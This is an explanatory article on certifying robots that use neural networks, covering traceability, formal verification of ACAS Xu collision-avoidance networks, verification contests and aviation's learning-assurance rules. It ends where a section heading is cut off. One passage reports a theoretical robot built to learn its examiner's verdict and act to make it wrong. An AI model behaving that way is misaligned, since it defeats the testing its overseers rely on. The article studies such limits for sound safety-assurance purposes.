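# Why AI-driven robot decisions are hard to certify when outcomes cannot be known or explained in advance

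## What certification asks of robot software

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves. Examples include factory arms, driverless cars, drones and the automatic functions of an aircraft. If a wrong movement could injure somebody, the robot often needs certification before it can be used. Certification is a formal finding by an authority or an accredited test house that a product meets stated safety requirements.

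For ordinary software, engineers have long obtained such a finding by writing down what the program must do and then showing, before use, that it does so. Over the past decade or so, however, robot builders have turned more and more to learned components. A learned component is a part of the software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour its developers fitted to data instead of writing out as rules. Learned components can pick out a pedestrian in a camera image, which hand-written rules never did well. But nobody can list in advance what such a component will output for every input, and when it fails, engineers often struggle to say why.

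### From a hazard to a line of code

For example, a factory arm may have a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object. The engineers first identify a hazard: the moving arm could strike a person. From this they derive the requirement that the arm must stop if the distance is below 0.5 m. They also assign the requirement an integrity level, which sets how reliable the stop must be. A small program compares the sensor's reading with the limit in one line of code (if distance < 0.5, stop), and a relay cuts power to the motors. A technician then checks that the arm stops at a reading of 0.49 m but not at 0.50 m or 0.51 m. The last test is to unplug the sensor, and this is usually when someone notices that the requirement doesn't cover a missing reading.

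An assessor can trace this chain in either direction. Every hazard should lead down to a requirement, a piece of design, some code and a test, and every line of code should lead back up to a requirement that justifies it. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, treats the upward direction as a separate aim and requires developers to show that they have introduced no untraceable material.

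The tests are convincing because people can read the code. If the sensor reports whole millimetres up to 5 m, it has 5,001 possible readings, and a script could try them all in a moment. Most programs, with or without neural networks, have far too many inputs for that. But anyone who reads the line above can see that it treats 0.31 and 0.32 alike, so one test can stand for a whole range. Standards build on this. For example, the aviation standard DO-178C calls for tests of the most critical airborne software to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

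All of this is verification, which checks that a program meets its written requirements. Validation checks that a system meeting those requirements is safe and useful in its real setting. Even in the toy example, a program can meet its requirements without being safe. Suppose the arm swings towards a person at 1 m/s while the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, and the sensor, relay and brakes together need 0.3 seconds to stop the arm. The gap closes by 0.78 m in that time. The program passes every verification test and the arm still hits the person, because the 0.5 m in the requirement is too short. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who work on dependable systems, describe the same chain in general terms in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). It runs from hazard to requirement, then to specification (a written statement of the output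 required for each kind of input), and finally to the finished program.

No one in the chain measures how likely the code is to be wrong. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will stick, but DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability, on the ground that the available methods do not give trustworthy results. Software approval has depended instead on careful process and on a chain that a second person can read, and no established statistic can replace that chain when it breaks.

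### A neural network in place of the rule

Suppose the arm keeps stopping for passing trolleys, and the factory owner wants it to stop only for people. The engineers replace the distance sensor with a camera and the one-line rule with a neural network.

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. The image enters as numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products and passes the totals through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer outputs a score, here between 0 and 1, for "person within 0.5 m". The weights start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. The developers run images with known answers through the network and compute the loss L, a single number that measures how wrong the scores are. For each weight w, they work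 out how L would change if w changed a little, then shift w a small step in the direction that lowers L, replacing it with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. They repeat this many thousands of times on randomly drawn batches of images and stop when the network does well on images they kept out of training. They then freeze the weights, so the network no longer learns once it is on the robot. For a network that outputs movements instead of a score, the training signal comes from human demonstrations or from trial and error, mostly in simulation.

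After the exchange, the top of the assessor's chain is unchanged, with the same hazard and the same requirement on the arm as a whole. The difficulty is in specifying the component, because nobody can write down which arrangements of brightness values count as a person. The labelled images have to serve as the specification instead, and they are a finite set of examples. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, trace much of a network's uncertainty to this reliance on examples. They say that the network's behaviour depends on how complete and correct the training data are, that the random search for weights can leave it wrong even on images it was trained on, and that its behaviour on new images is largely unpredictable.

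At lower levels, the code is no longer informative, because it consists of multiplications and additions that could equally be used to detect cats. Whatever corresponds to the requirement is spread across the weights, and an assessor cannot trace any single weight back to "person". Full code coverage becomes trivial to achieve, because almost any image makes the computer run almost every line. An assessor also cannot tell from reading the program whether the result of one test holds for similar inputs. Rueß and Burton point to attacks in which changing one pixel was enough to fool an image classifier.

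Without that shortcut, every possible input would need its own test. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, much coarser than anything a robot would use, has 10,000 pixels with 256 possible values each. That allows 256 to the power 10,000 different images, or about 10 to the power 24,082. A computer that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested roughly 10 to the power 26 or 27. Nearly all of the possible images are static that no camera will ever deliver, so the comparison is a little unfair. But nobody knows how to define the set of images that a camera might deliver, and that set is also far too large to list. EN 50716 is cautious and does not recommend artificial intelligence or machine learning at any integrity level.

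### Determinism, predictability and explainability

People who discuss these systems often run three properties together, and complaints about "unpredictable AI" can mean any of them.

Determinism means that the same input always gives the same output. A neural network whose weights no longer change is deterministic if its arithmetic is done the same way every time, even if its outputs are strange. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and chips that split sums among many processors may vary the order from run to run. Engineers can prevent this variation, but doing so helps less than one might hope because a camera in a real factory hardly ever delivers exactly the same image twice.

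A component is predictable if people can know what it will do before it runs. Anyone can tell what the one-line rule will do at 0.3172 m without trying it, but the only general way to find out what the network will output for a new image is to run it. So a component can be perfectly repeatable and still often produce outputs its makers did not expect.

Explainability is whether anyone can say, after the fact, why the network gave a particular output. An engineer can always print out every multiplication that led to the score, but that complete record is nearly useless to an investigator who wants to know whether the dark overalls or the low sun caused the output, and whether the same thing will happen tomorrow. Researchers have no universally accepted definitions of explainability, transparency or interpretability, according to a review of the field by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026),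 in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*.

A model can predict well and still explain its predictions badly. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) presents a theorem showing that a reliable model and a compromised one can have identical accuracy, calibration (whether a stated confidence of 90 per cent is right nine times in ten) and results on every other check made on predictions alone, yet differ without limit in how faithful their explanations are and how they behave once deployed. An assessor who looks only at test scores could not tell two such models apart. The theorem shows that such pairs can exist, but not how often a robot maker would meet one.

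### Obstacles to approval

Formal verification partly addresses the sheer number of inputs. It is a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every input in a stated set, so nobody has to list the inputs one by one. But someone must still state the set and the property, and a computer must be able to complete the proof. Farrell and colleagues name scalability as a current limit, and they count it as an open problem to turn results about a network in isolation into guarantees about a whole robot. A robot works in a closed loop, where each action changes the next input, so a small error in one image can lead the robot into a situation that nobody analysed.

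A missing specification is harder to work around, because both proofs and tests need something to compare the output with. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report on trust in autonomous systems, found it unclear even how to establish the specifications for certifying these systems. Six years later, Farrell and colleagues still call for new languages to specify what a vision system should do. In one of their examples, a vehicle's software mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. In another, mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign does little harm, while mistaking it for a 30 mph limit could kill somebody, but a simple count of errors gives both mistakes the same weight.

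Some failures are too rare to observe in testing. Suppose that society will tolerate a certain dangerous failure once in a hundred million hours of operation. One machine running day and night would need about 11,400 years to accumulate that many hours, and a thousand machines would need more than eleven years. A clean record also applies only to the version of the software that was running at the time. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore hold that testing alone cannot establish that very rare failures are rare enough. For ordinary programs, the readable chain provided the missing evidence.

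When a robot's decision is hard to explain, its software is harder to repair and blame is harder to assign. If the one-line rule proves wrong, an engineer can change 0.5 to 0.9, and everybody can see that nothing else has changed. Retraining a network on the images it got wrong may shift all of its weights, and an error that disappears in one place can return in another. Regulators, accident investigators and courts also use explanations, and Farrell and colleagues list fault-tracing and liability claims among those uses.

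Approval is also given at one point in time, and conditions can change afterwards. Rueß and Burton observe that the operating domain, meaning the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and users in which a system is approved to work, can shift until it contains things that no designer considered. The robot may change too. Some researchers want robots that keep learning throughout their working lives, and the network in such a robot would not stay fixed after approval. It is unclear how anyone would test a robot without knowing which situations it will meet and what it will learn from them, or how its owner would know that, in learning a new skill, it had not lost an old one that kept people safe.

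The last obstacle is the open-ended task. Hazard analysis starts from the machine's purpose. A robot that accepts any spoken instruction has no fixed purpose, so the list of hazards at the top of the chain can never be complete. Some of what people want from such a robot is also hard to state exactly. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a robot that should be polite and let people pass when that is culturally appropriate.

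### A forecast of each action, or a bound on harm

In *Which AI for robotics?*, a roadmap for the field published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that robots relying on machine learning alone will be prone to failures that nobody can predict or fully explain afterwards. According to the roadmap, most future robots will work in traffic or close to people, and no regulatory agency would approve them unless their makers can predict their behaviour, meet performance guarantees, and explain and correct failures. Billard and colleagues consider explaining and correcting failures infeasible at present with "model-free deep learning", that is, networks with no explicit model of the robot or its world.

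This is the judgement of eleven experienced roboticists, who cite no regulator or refused application to support it. It concerns robots controlled by a network alone, since Billard and colleagues make it while recommending that engineers combine learning with physical models and with control methods that carry provable guarantees. In the same article, they also mention pilot projects for fully autonomous driving under way in certain cities. Someone allowed those cars on the road, although it is doubtful that anyone could forecast each of their actions.

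Safety engineers argue that certification has never required knowing outcomes in advance. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, which allows some risk. Bloomfield and Rushby describe assurance as a justified claim that failures stay within a bound, and engineers can sometimes justify that claim while assuming very little about the learned component. In their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they advise engineers to treat the network as an untrusted black box and to check or override it from outside with a runtime guard, a simpler and separately checked program that steps in when a safety limit is near. They call the aim "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI".

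Suppose that people come within reach of the factory arm ten times an hour and that, in the worst case, the network never stops the arm. The engineers also install the old distance sensor and relay, which cut the power whatever the network outputs. If that circuit fails on one approach in ten million, the arm will be moving with a person in reach about once in a million hours. This figure depends on the number of approaches, the reliability of a simple circuit, and the network being unable to interfere with that circuit, so the engineers can calculate it without predicting any of the network's outputs.

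It also makes the arm stop for trolleys again, because the old sensor cannot tell them from people, so the owner loses the benefit the network was meant to provide. Farrell and colleagues warn more generally that engineers may constrain a system until it is safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous. A guard that could tell people from trolleys would need a camera and very likely a network of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may contain AI too, and somebody would then have to justify the claim about the guard. Another advantage of the arm, which other robots lack, is that it has a safe state, a condition it can enter at any time that harms nobody. For the arm, this means standing still with the power off. An aircraft in flight has no such state.

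The two positions are closer than they look. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that engineers know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the critical properties required of it, and they do not think good statistics are enough. They ask for that knowledge about the system as a whole but give up on having it for the network. Billard and colleagues want conventional models beside the learned ones. The two sides disagree about whether harm can be bounded while the network stays opaque, and the answer may well differ from one machine to another. The roadmap's demand that makers explain and correct failures also remains unmet, since an investigator cannot use a bound on how often failures occur to work out why a particular one happened.

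*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) proposed splitting an autonomous system into three layers and working out certification for each, which would at least confine the hard part. Farrell and colleagues, whose review grew out of a June 2024 workshop of about thirty people, find the clearest successes in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can tightly bound the environment. For a robot that inspects nuclear plants, they describe a safety system that is physically separate from the control system, like the relay beside the network. They judge existing standards a poor fit for systems that learn and adapt in open settings, and they have no settled answer to how many tests are enough. They hope to see reusable patterns for safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) in ten to twenty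 years, and broad acceptance by regulators in more than twenty.

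## An aircraft collision-avoidance network put to mathematical proof

ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, with "u" for unmanned) advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a mid-air collision. The system tracks one nearby aircraft, the intruder. Once a second, it gives its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five advisories: no turn, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

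The designers worked out this advice in advance. They modelled an encounter as a series of steps in which the aircraft's next positions depend on their current positions, the chosen turn and chance. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible endings, to find the best advice for each situation, and stored the results in a lookup table. The table was very large, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space.

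Seven quantities determine the advice. Five are numerical inputs to a network: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two, the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds), determine which of 45 networks runs. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. The network outputs a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

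This is about as easy as proof gets for a learned component. The networks have few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and nobody disputes what must not happen. They are also tiny by current standards, with about 13,000 stored numbers each.

### How a proof about a network works

The first step is to write down a property. One of the original properties for ACAS Xu is that the network will command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. Mathematically, this is a range for each of the five inputs and the condition that "no turn" does not have the lowest score. A proof tool then searches for a counterexample, an input within the ranges whose output breaks the condition. It may find one, show that none exists, or run out of time.

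Work of this kind on ACAS Xu began with Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It uses the shape of the function in each neuron, max(0, z), which engineers call a ReLU and whose graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. If we knew which side of zero z was on for every neuron, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and linear programming, a standard technique from the 1940s, could find its largest output exactly. But the side can change from one input to the next.

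A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how the tools deal with this. Let x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and let

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that takes the least computation is to work out the range of each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for h2, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it is above 1.5, so it doesn't prove the requirement. It is too loose because the calculation allows h1 and h2 to both reach 1 at once, which would require x1 to be larger than x2 and x2 to be larger than x1.

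Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 is 0 and y equals x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, then h1 is 0 and y equals x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, which the network reaches when one input is 1 and the other is 0. The requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs, and the tool had to check only the two cases.

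In the toy network, one question determined the state of both neurons. In general, each neuron needs its own question, and each question can double the number of cases, so a network with n neurons can have 2ⁿ cases. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Proof tools rarely go through all of these. Within a limited range of inputs, many neurons stay on one side of zero, so the tool need not split on them. It also stops splitting a case once easily computed bounds show that the requirement is met. Most of the leading tools use this combination of splitting and bounding, called branch and bound. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) describes another way to reduce the work. It joins a large network and a smaller substitute into one network whose output is the difference between the two, and then bounds that difference. If the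 difference never exceeds ε, and the small network meets the requirement with at least ε to spare, the large one meets it too.

The explosion never fully disappears, though. Since 2020 researchers have held an annual contest, VNN-COMP, in which rival tools try to prove or refute the same list of properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of logic puzzles turned into networks. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0). Half of the neurons check whether the puzzle's conditions hold, and the other half detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A tool that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle, and most computer scientists doubt that any program can be. Another test set starts from ordinary networks and rewrites them so that they compute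 exactly the same outputs but are harder to analyse. The effort of verification therefore depends on how a network's weights are arranged as well as on what the network does.

The tools for verifying ACAS Xu itself have improved greatly. Ten properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks, give 186 checks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each check. MathWorks' tutorial *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now shows users of the company's 2026 software how to prove these properties with the tool that won that year's contest.

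### From one answer to a whole encounter

A proof that the network will command a turn does not show that the turn prevents a collision, because the aircraft's relative positions change as it responds, and a second later a different network may give different advice. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that this closed loop of networks and aircraft is safe at every speed and angle for which the networks were trained.

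Bak and Tran's model makes the system's task easy. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also keeps its speed, has error-free sensors, and follows all advice instantly and exactly. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range. An encounter counts as unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, which the analysis checks once a second. Bak and Tran acknowledge that real intruders turn and real pilots hesitate, but a system ought to be safe at least under ideal conditions.

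Bak and Tran add a step that rounds the positions, speeds and heading before the networks receive them. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the networks can be checked by running them rather than by reasoning about their neurons. There are still too many inputs to run them all, so Bak and Tran start from the collisions and work backwards. For a small group of collision states, they compute exactly where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last piece of advice. They run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states and keep only the ones in which the networks would have given that advice. Then they go back another second. If no earlier states remain, nothing can lead to that group of collisions. If they reach a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, they have found a route from a normal start to a collision.

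The first attempt rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. This gave 4 groups of positions, 11 of ownship speeds, 12 of intruder speeds and 240 of headings. Combined with 5 kinds of previous advice and 2 kinds of vertical movement, these made 1,267,200 starting partitions.

The computer usually found a collision within a minute, without having to work through them all. The rounding might have caused the collision, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks and exact inputs, and the aircraft collided again. If the aircraft had missed each other, the next step would have been to halve the rounding intervals and repeat the search. Bak and Tran prove that this process must end either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a real collision in the original one.

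In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran think a longer range might fix this, though the networks would probably need retraining. A tail-chase is more worrying. The intruder comes from behind, and the ownship is already moving away from its path. The system then commands a turn that steers the ownship back into the intruder's path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the advice.

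In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the intruder flies slowly, at 390.1 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and the value for its direction jumps from −π to π, although the aircraft have hardly moved. Bak and Tran call this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. Investigators usually can't explain a neural network's behavior this well, but here they could because a person can read the inputs.

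These networks are a compressed copy of an early prototype of ACAS Xu, not the fielded system, so the collisions are not evidence about aircraft in service. The analysis also does not establish whether the original lookup table would give the same bad advice.

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship restricted to 1,000–1,200 feet per second and with finer rounding. This time the proof succeeded, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they lowered the range to 950–1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system with the ownship flying at 964.1 feet per second.

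This is not much help as a restriction on use, since 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h and few drones could comply. The proof also covers only the version with rounded inputs. A network can give different advice for an exact distance and for its rounded value, so the original could still be unsafe at speeds where the rounded system is safe. A manufacturer could build the rounding step into the product, so that the proof covers the system that flies. Bak and Tran suggest that this could be attractive for certification, although the advice would usually be slightly worse. The system would then behave much like the large lookup table the designers started with.

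Other researchers had already analysed closed loops. One group proved safety for a related system with smaller networks, at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, in 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of their larger networks safe at the same two speeds in about a minute. This difference somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because the older method can also account for sensor errors and pilot delay. Other groups had verified the same networks as Bak and Tran, but only for specific scenarios with small sets of starting positions.

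### The same search by random simulation

Engineers normally test a system like this by simulating a large number of encounters. Earlier researchers simulated 1.5 million encounters for these networks, drawn from statistical models of how real aircraft manoeuvre. With errors in sensing and control included, they estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000. But a simulation with noisy sensors cannot easily show whether the noise or the advice caused a collision.

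Bak and Tran therefore ran simulations under their own ideal assumptions, picking the starting angles and speeds at random from the full ranges. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for level flight, where both aircraft stay at the same altitude, and another 100 for aircraft whose altitudes converge. In level flight, a batch contained on average 17.07 unsafe paths, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With converging altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about seven in 150 million encounters. Most of those batches must have contained none, so an engineer who ran only one would probably have found no unsafe paths.

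In level flight, simulation showed that the system was unsafe but understated the range of speeds at which collisions could occur. The ownship never flew faster than 452.3 feet per second in the simulated collisions, but the backward search found a collision at 881.6. With converging altitudes, the fastest simulated collision was at 343.0 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964.1. Someone setting the operating domain from the simulations might have wrongly declared all speeds above 500 feet per second safe.

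A known collision path does not by itself mean that a regulator should refuse a system. The random encounters do not reflect how often such situations arise in real airspace, so "one in 88,000" is not an accident rate. No collision-avoidance system can protect a slow aircraft from a faster one that is trying to hit it. The usual measure compares the number of near collisions with and without the system, so a system that prevents a thousand and causes one scores very well. Bak and Tran object that this measure conceals the one the system causes. Their search finds such cases so that engineers can examine them individually, but it does not estimate how likely they are. An assessor judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable would want both the overall comparison and the individual cases.

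### Theorems against a universal method

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) argue in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* that proofs about robots face limits that faster computers cannot remove. They adapt Rice's theorem, a classic result about properties of what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. They prove the same for robots, under mild conditions on the property, and give obeying the traffic rules as an example.

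A car example illustrates their argument. Given a program that sometimes makes a car break the traffic rules, we can build a new car for any computation. The new car stands still while it runs the computation in the background, and starts to drive like the rule-breaking program if the computation ever finishes. It therefore breaks the traffic rules if and only if the computation finishes. A method that could tell for every car whether it breaks the rules could also tell for every computation whether it will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

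The theorem assumes robots that have the full power of an idealised computer with unlimited memory, or that can pass the work to one. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that the question is decidable when finite-state machines can describe both the robot's behaviour and the property. Every real robot has finite memory, but this is of limited help because the number of states can still be far too large to search.

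The word "every" matters more, because the theorem rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for every robot program, including programs built to be undecidable. It does not rule out a proof about a particular program, such as the one for the rounded ACAS Xu networks at high speed. Unlike the theorem's imaginary judge, an assessor can also refuse to decide. If a manufacturer cannot supply a proof, the assessor can reject the robot without settling whether it is safe. This will keep out all unsafe robots, along with some safe ones.

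Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also prove a result about testing. They consider an examiner who may read the robot's program and then test the robot for a limited time, and the robot may learn the examiner's verdict. They construct a robot that waits for the verdict and then acts to make it wrong. This does not require unlimited computing power, but the robot must be designed to react to its own examination. They conclude that engineers should make systems correct by construction instead of hoping to check them afterwards, and most safety assessors would agree.

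Hasan (2026) makes a second argument in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan treats one decision by an AI system as a string x that contains the input, the output and the safety policy. Hasan proves that any fixed, reliable proof system has a limit, and when n is above that limit, the system can never prove the combined statement "x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n".

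The proof is short. If the system could prove such a statement for a very large n, a short program could search through all proofs, stop at the first proof of such a statement for that n, and print the x it mentions. The program would need to contain little more than the digits of n, so it would be a short description of x, and the statement would be false.

Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity, but that does not follow. His theorem is about proving compliance and complexity together, and the complexity is the part that resists proof. If the policy is "the output must be either stop or go" and the input is a photograph full of random noise, anybody can confirm compliance by reading the output, however complex the photograph is. Hasan himself recommends attaching a proof to each decision, so he does not think that single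 cases are impossible to prove. Neither paper gives an assessor a reason to reject a valid proof about a particular robot, though an assessor should still ask what the proof assumes.

### Rounding errors and faulty provers

Most proof tools use exact arithmetic, but the chip on the robot rounds after every step. A network might, for example, add 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtract 100,000,000. The exact answer is 1. In the usual 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits, the computer stores 100,000,001 as 100,000,000, so it gets 0. A tool could therefore prove that the output always exceeds 0.5 even though the robot's output is always 0. Sensible networks don't contain such a crude calculation, but small rounding errors can add up over many layers and may break a property that holds in exact arithmetic by a very thin margin.

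The organisers of VNN-COMP have changed their rules to deal with this. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample if it broke the property to within a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, two tools could then give opposite answers and both count as correct, because one had proved the exact property while the other had refuted a slightly relaxed version. In 2026 the organisers re-ran every counterexample on a fixed version of one program, with no tolerance on the inputs. If an output fell short of violating the property by less than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result no longer counted against other tools that reported a proof. The organisers concede that this makes the contest repeatable but does not settle what is true in such borderline cases.

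Bak and Tran avoid most of the difficulty because they run the networks instead of reasoning about them. PyRAT's developers say the French tool accounts for rounding on ordinary processors. For certification, a proof would have to match the arithmetic of the actual chip, and a manufacturer who later changed the chip might have to redo the proof.

The proof tools can also contain bugs. In the contest, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, and some of the tests exist only to catch tools that claim false proofs. One newcomer in 2026 lost points because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. Two researchers at Stony Brook University, one of them Bak, had an AI coding assistant write the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months. An assessor who accepts a proof also accepts the program that produced it, and would presumably want to know more about that program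 than its contest ranking. The entrants also differ in what they mean by a positive result. SobolBox, for example, reports a property as true when an extensive search has found no violation, and its developer openly describes those answers as unsound.

### Larger networks and camera images

The contest includes networks far larger than those of ACAS Xu, which indicates what the teams were willing to attempt but not what they solved. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed it in the "extended" track, for tests that fewer than half of the participants wanted to include. By 2026 it had moved to the regular track, along with a traffic-sign reader and a small object detector. The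 regular track grew from 16 sets of tests to 24.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the properties for VGGNet-16 allow only a single pixel to change, so most neurons stay on one side of zero and little splitting is necessary. The harder properties are set for smaller networks. The contest's vision transformers, a type of network used in many current AI systems, have at most 76,000 parameters and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The object detector is a well-known model whose main part was replaced with a much smaller one, and its images were reduced to 52 by 52 pixels.

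Engineers can train networks so that proofs about them become easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, was right on 83.54 per cent of the test images. For 66.04 per cent, a tool could also prove that the answer stayed right under any change of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, was right on 57.19 per cent, and the tool could prove that the answer stayed right under such changes for 35.49 per cent. The time limit was 1,000 seconds per image. Across six networks of this kind, about 5 per cent of 60,000 checks ran out of time, with 14 per cent for the worst network.

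Faster tools would help with all of that, but not with writing down the right property. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is directly ahead" can be defined as a range of angles. Camera images allow no such definition, so researchers instead take one photograph with a known label and prove that the network's label stays the same if every pixel changes by a tiny amount. The proof does not extend to a photograph taken from a metre further left. If the network mislabelled the original photograph, the proof would show only that it gives the same wrong label to nearly identical images.

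Researchers have tried to describe more natural changes. One set of tests in the contest comes from indoor robotics and covers slight camera movements, including shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. Any working robot vibrates far more than that. Bak and Tran's rounding method does not solve the problem either, because there are far too many possible images to run one by one, even if they are coarse and in pure black and white.

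A more promising approach is to use a second network to generate the images. The contest includes a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. Its developers trained an image generator that takes four numbers and produces the corresponding view. Two of the numbers give the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. Together, the generator and controller form one network with four inputs, fewer than ACAS Xu has, and a tool can prove properties about every position on the taxiway. The proof holds for every view that the generator can produce. The developers still have to establish by other means whether a real camera will ever deliver a view outside that set, for example on a wet morning or with a truck parked beside the centre line.

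## A runway-finding camera and aviation's draft rules for machine learning

Nobody can yet prove a property for every view a real camera might capture, so aviation regulators have looked for other kinds of evidence. One of their main test cases is a landing aid from Daedalean, a Swiss company. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean used it as the running example in a 2020 joint study, Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). A second study, CoDANN II (2021), dealt with a traffic detector. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then worked with Daedalean on the landing aid for a year and observed it in flight. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), written for Daedalean under an FAA contract, describes that project.

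The system guides small aircraft onto hard-surfaced runways in daylight and good visibility, using a forward-looking camera as its only external sensor. One neural network draws a box around each runway it detects and gives the box a confidence score. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, a second network examines that part of the image and outputs numbers that describe the runway's shape. Ordinary software then uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from these numbers. For example, if the runway looks half as wide as before, the aircraft is about twice as far away. The system reports where the aircraft is relative to the runway and how far it is from the planned descent path, with an uncertainty for each figure.

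On a typical descent path of 3 degrees, an aircraft 1 km from the touchdown point should be about 52 m up. If the system reports 52 m when the true height is 30 m, a pilot with a clear view would probably notice, but an autopilot with no other source of information would fly on. Balduzzi and colleagues consider both pilot assistance and full autonomy. Using the same network for full autonomy requires much stronger evidence, because aviation grades software by the worst thing its failure could cause. These grades, called design assurance levels (DAL), run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety.

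### Tracing requirements to data

One requirement might be accurate guidance when the sun is low. An assessor cannot trace that requirement to particular weights, as with the factory arm's network, and Balduzzi and colleagues accept this limit. EASA (2026) also acknowledges, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, that engineers may not be able to describe such a system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones.

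With machine learning, an assessor traces the low-sun requirement through the data to a test result, rather than to a piece of code. To meet the requirement, the developers need images taken in low sun at many runways and distances. The assessor can then check that they collected such images, labelled them correctly, used some for training, and tested the finished network on others.

EASA calls this approach learning assurance: planned work to find and correct errors in the data and the training, and to show that the network performs well enough on images it has never received. The CoDANN studies arranged this work into a W-shaped process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side and checks covering larger parts of the system up the right. The W adds a second descent and ascent in the middle for the learned component.

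### The W-shaped process, step by step

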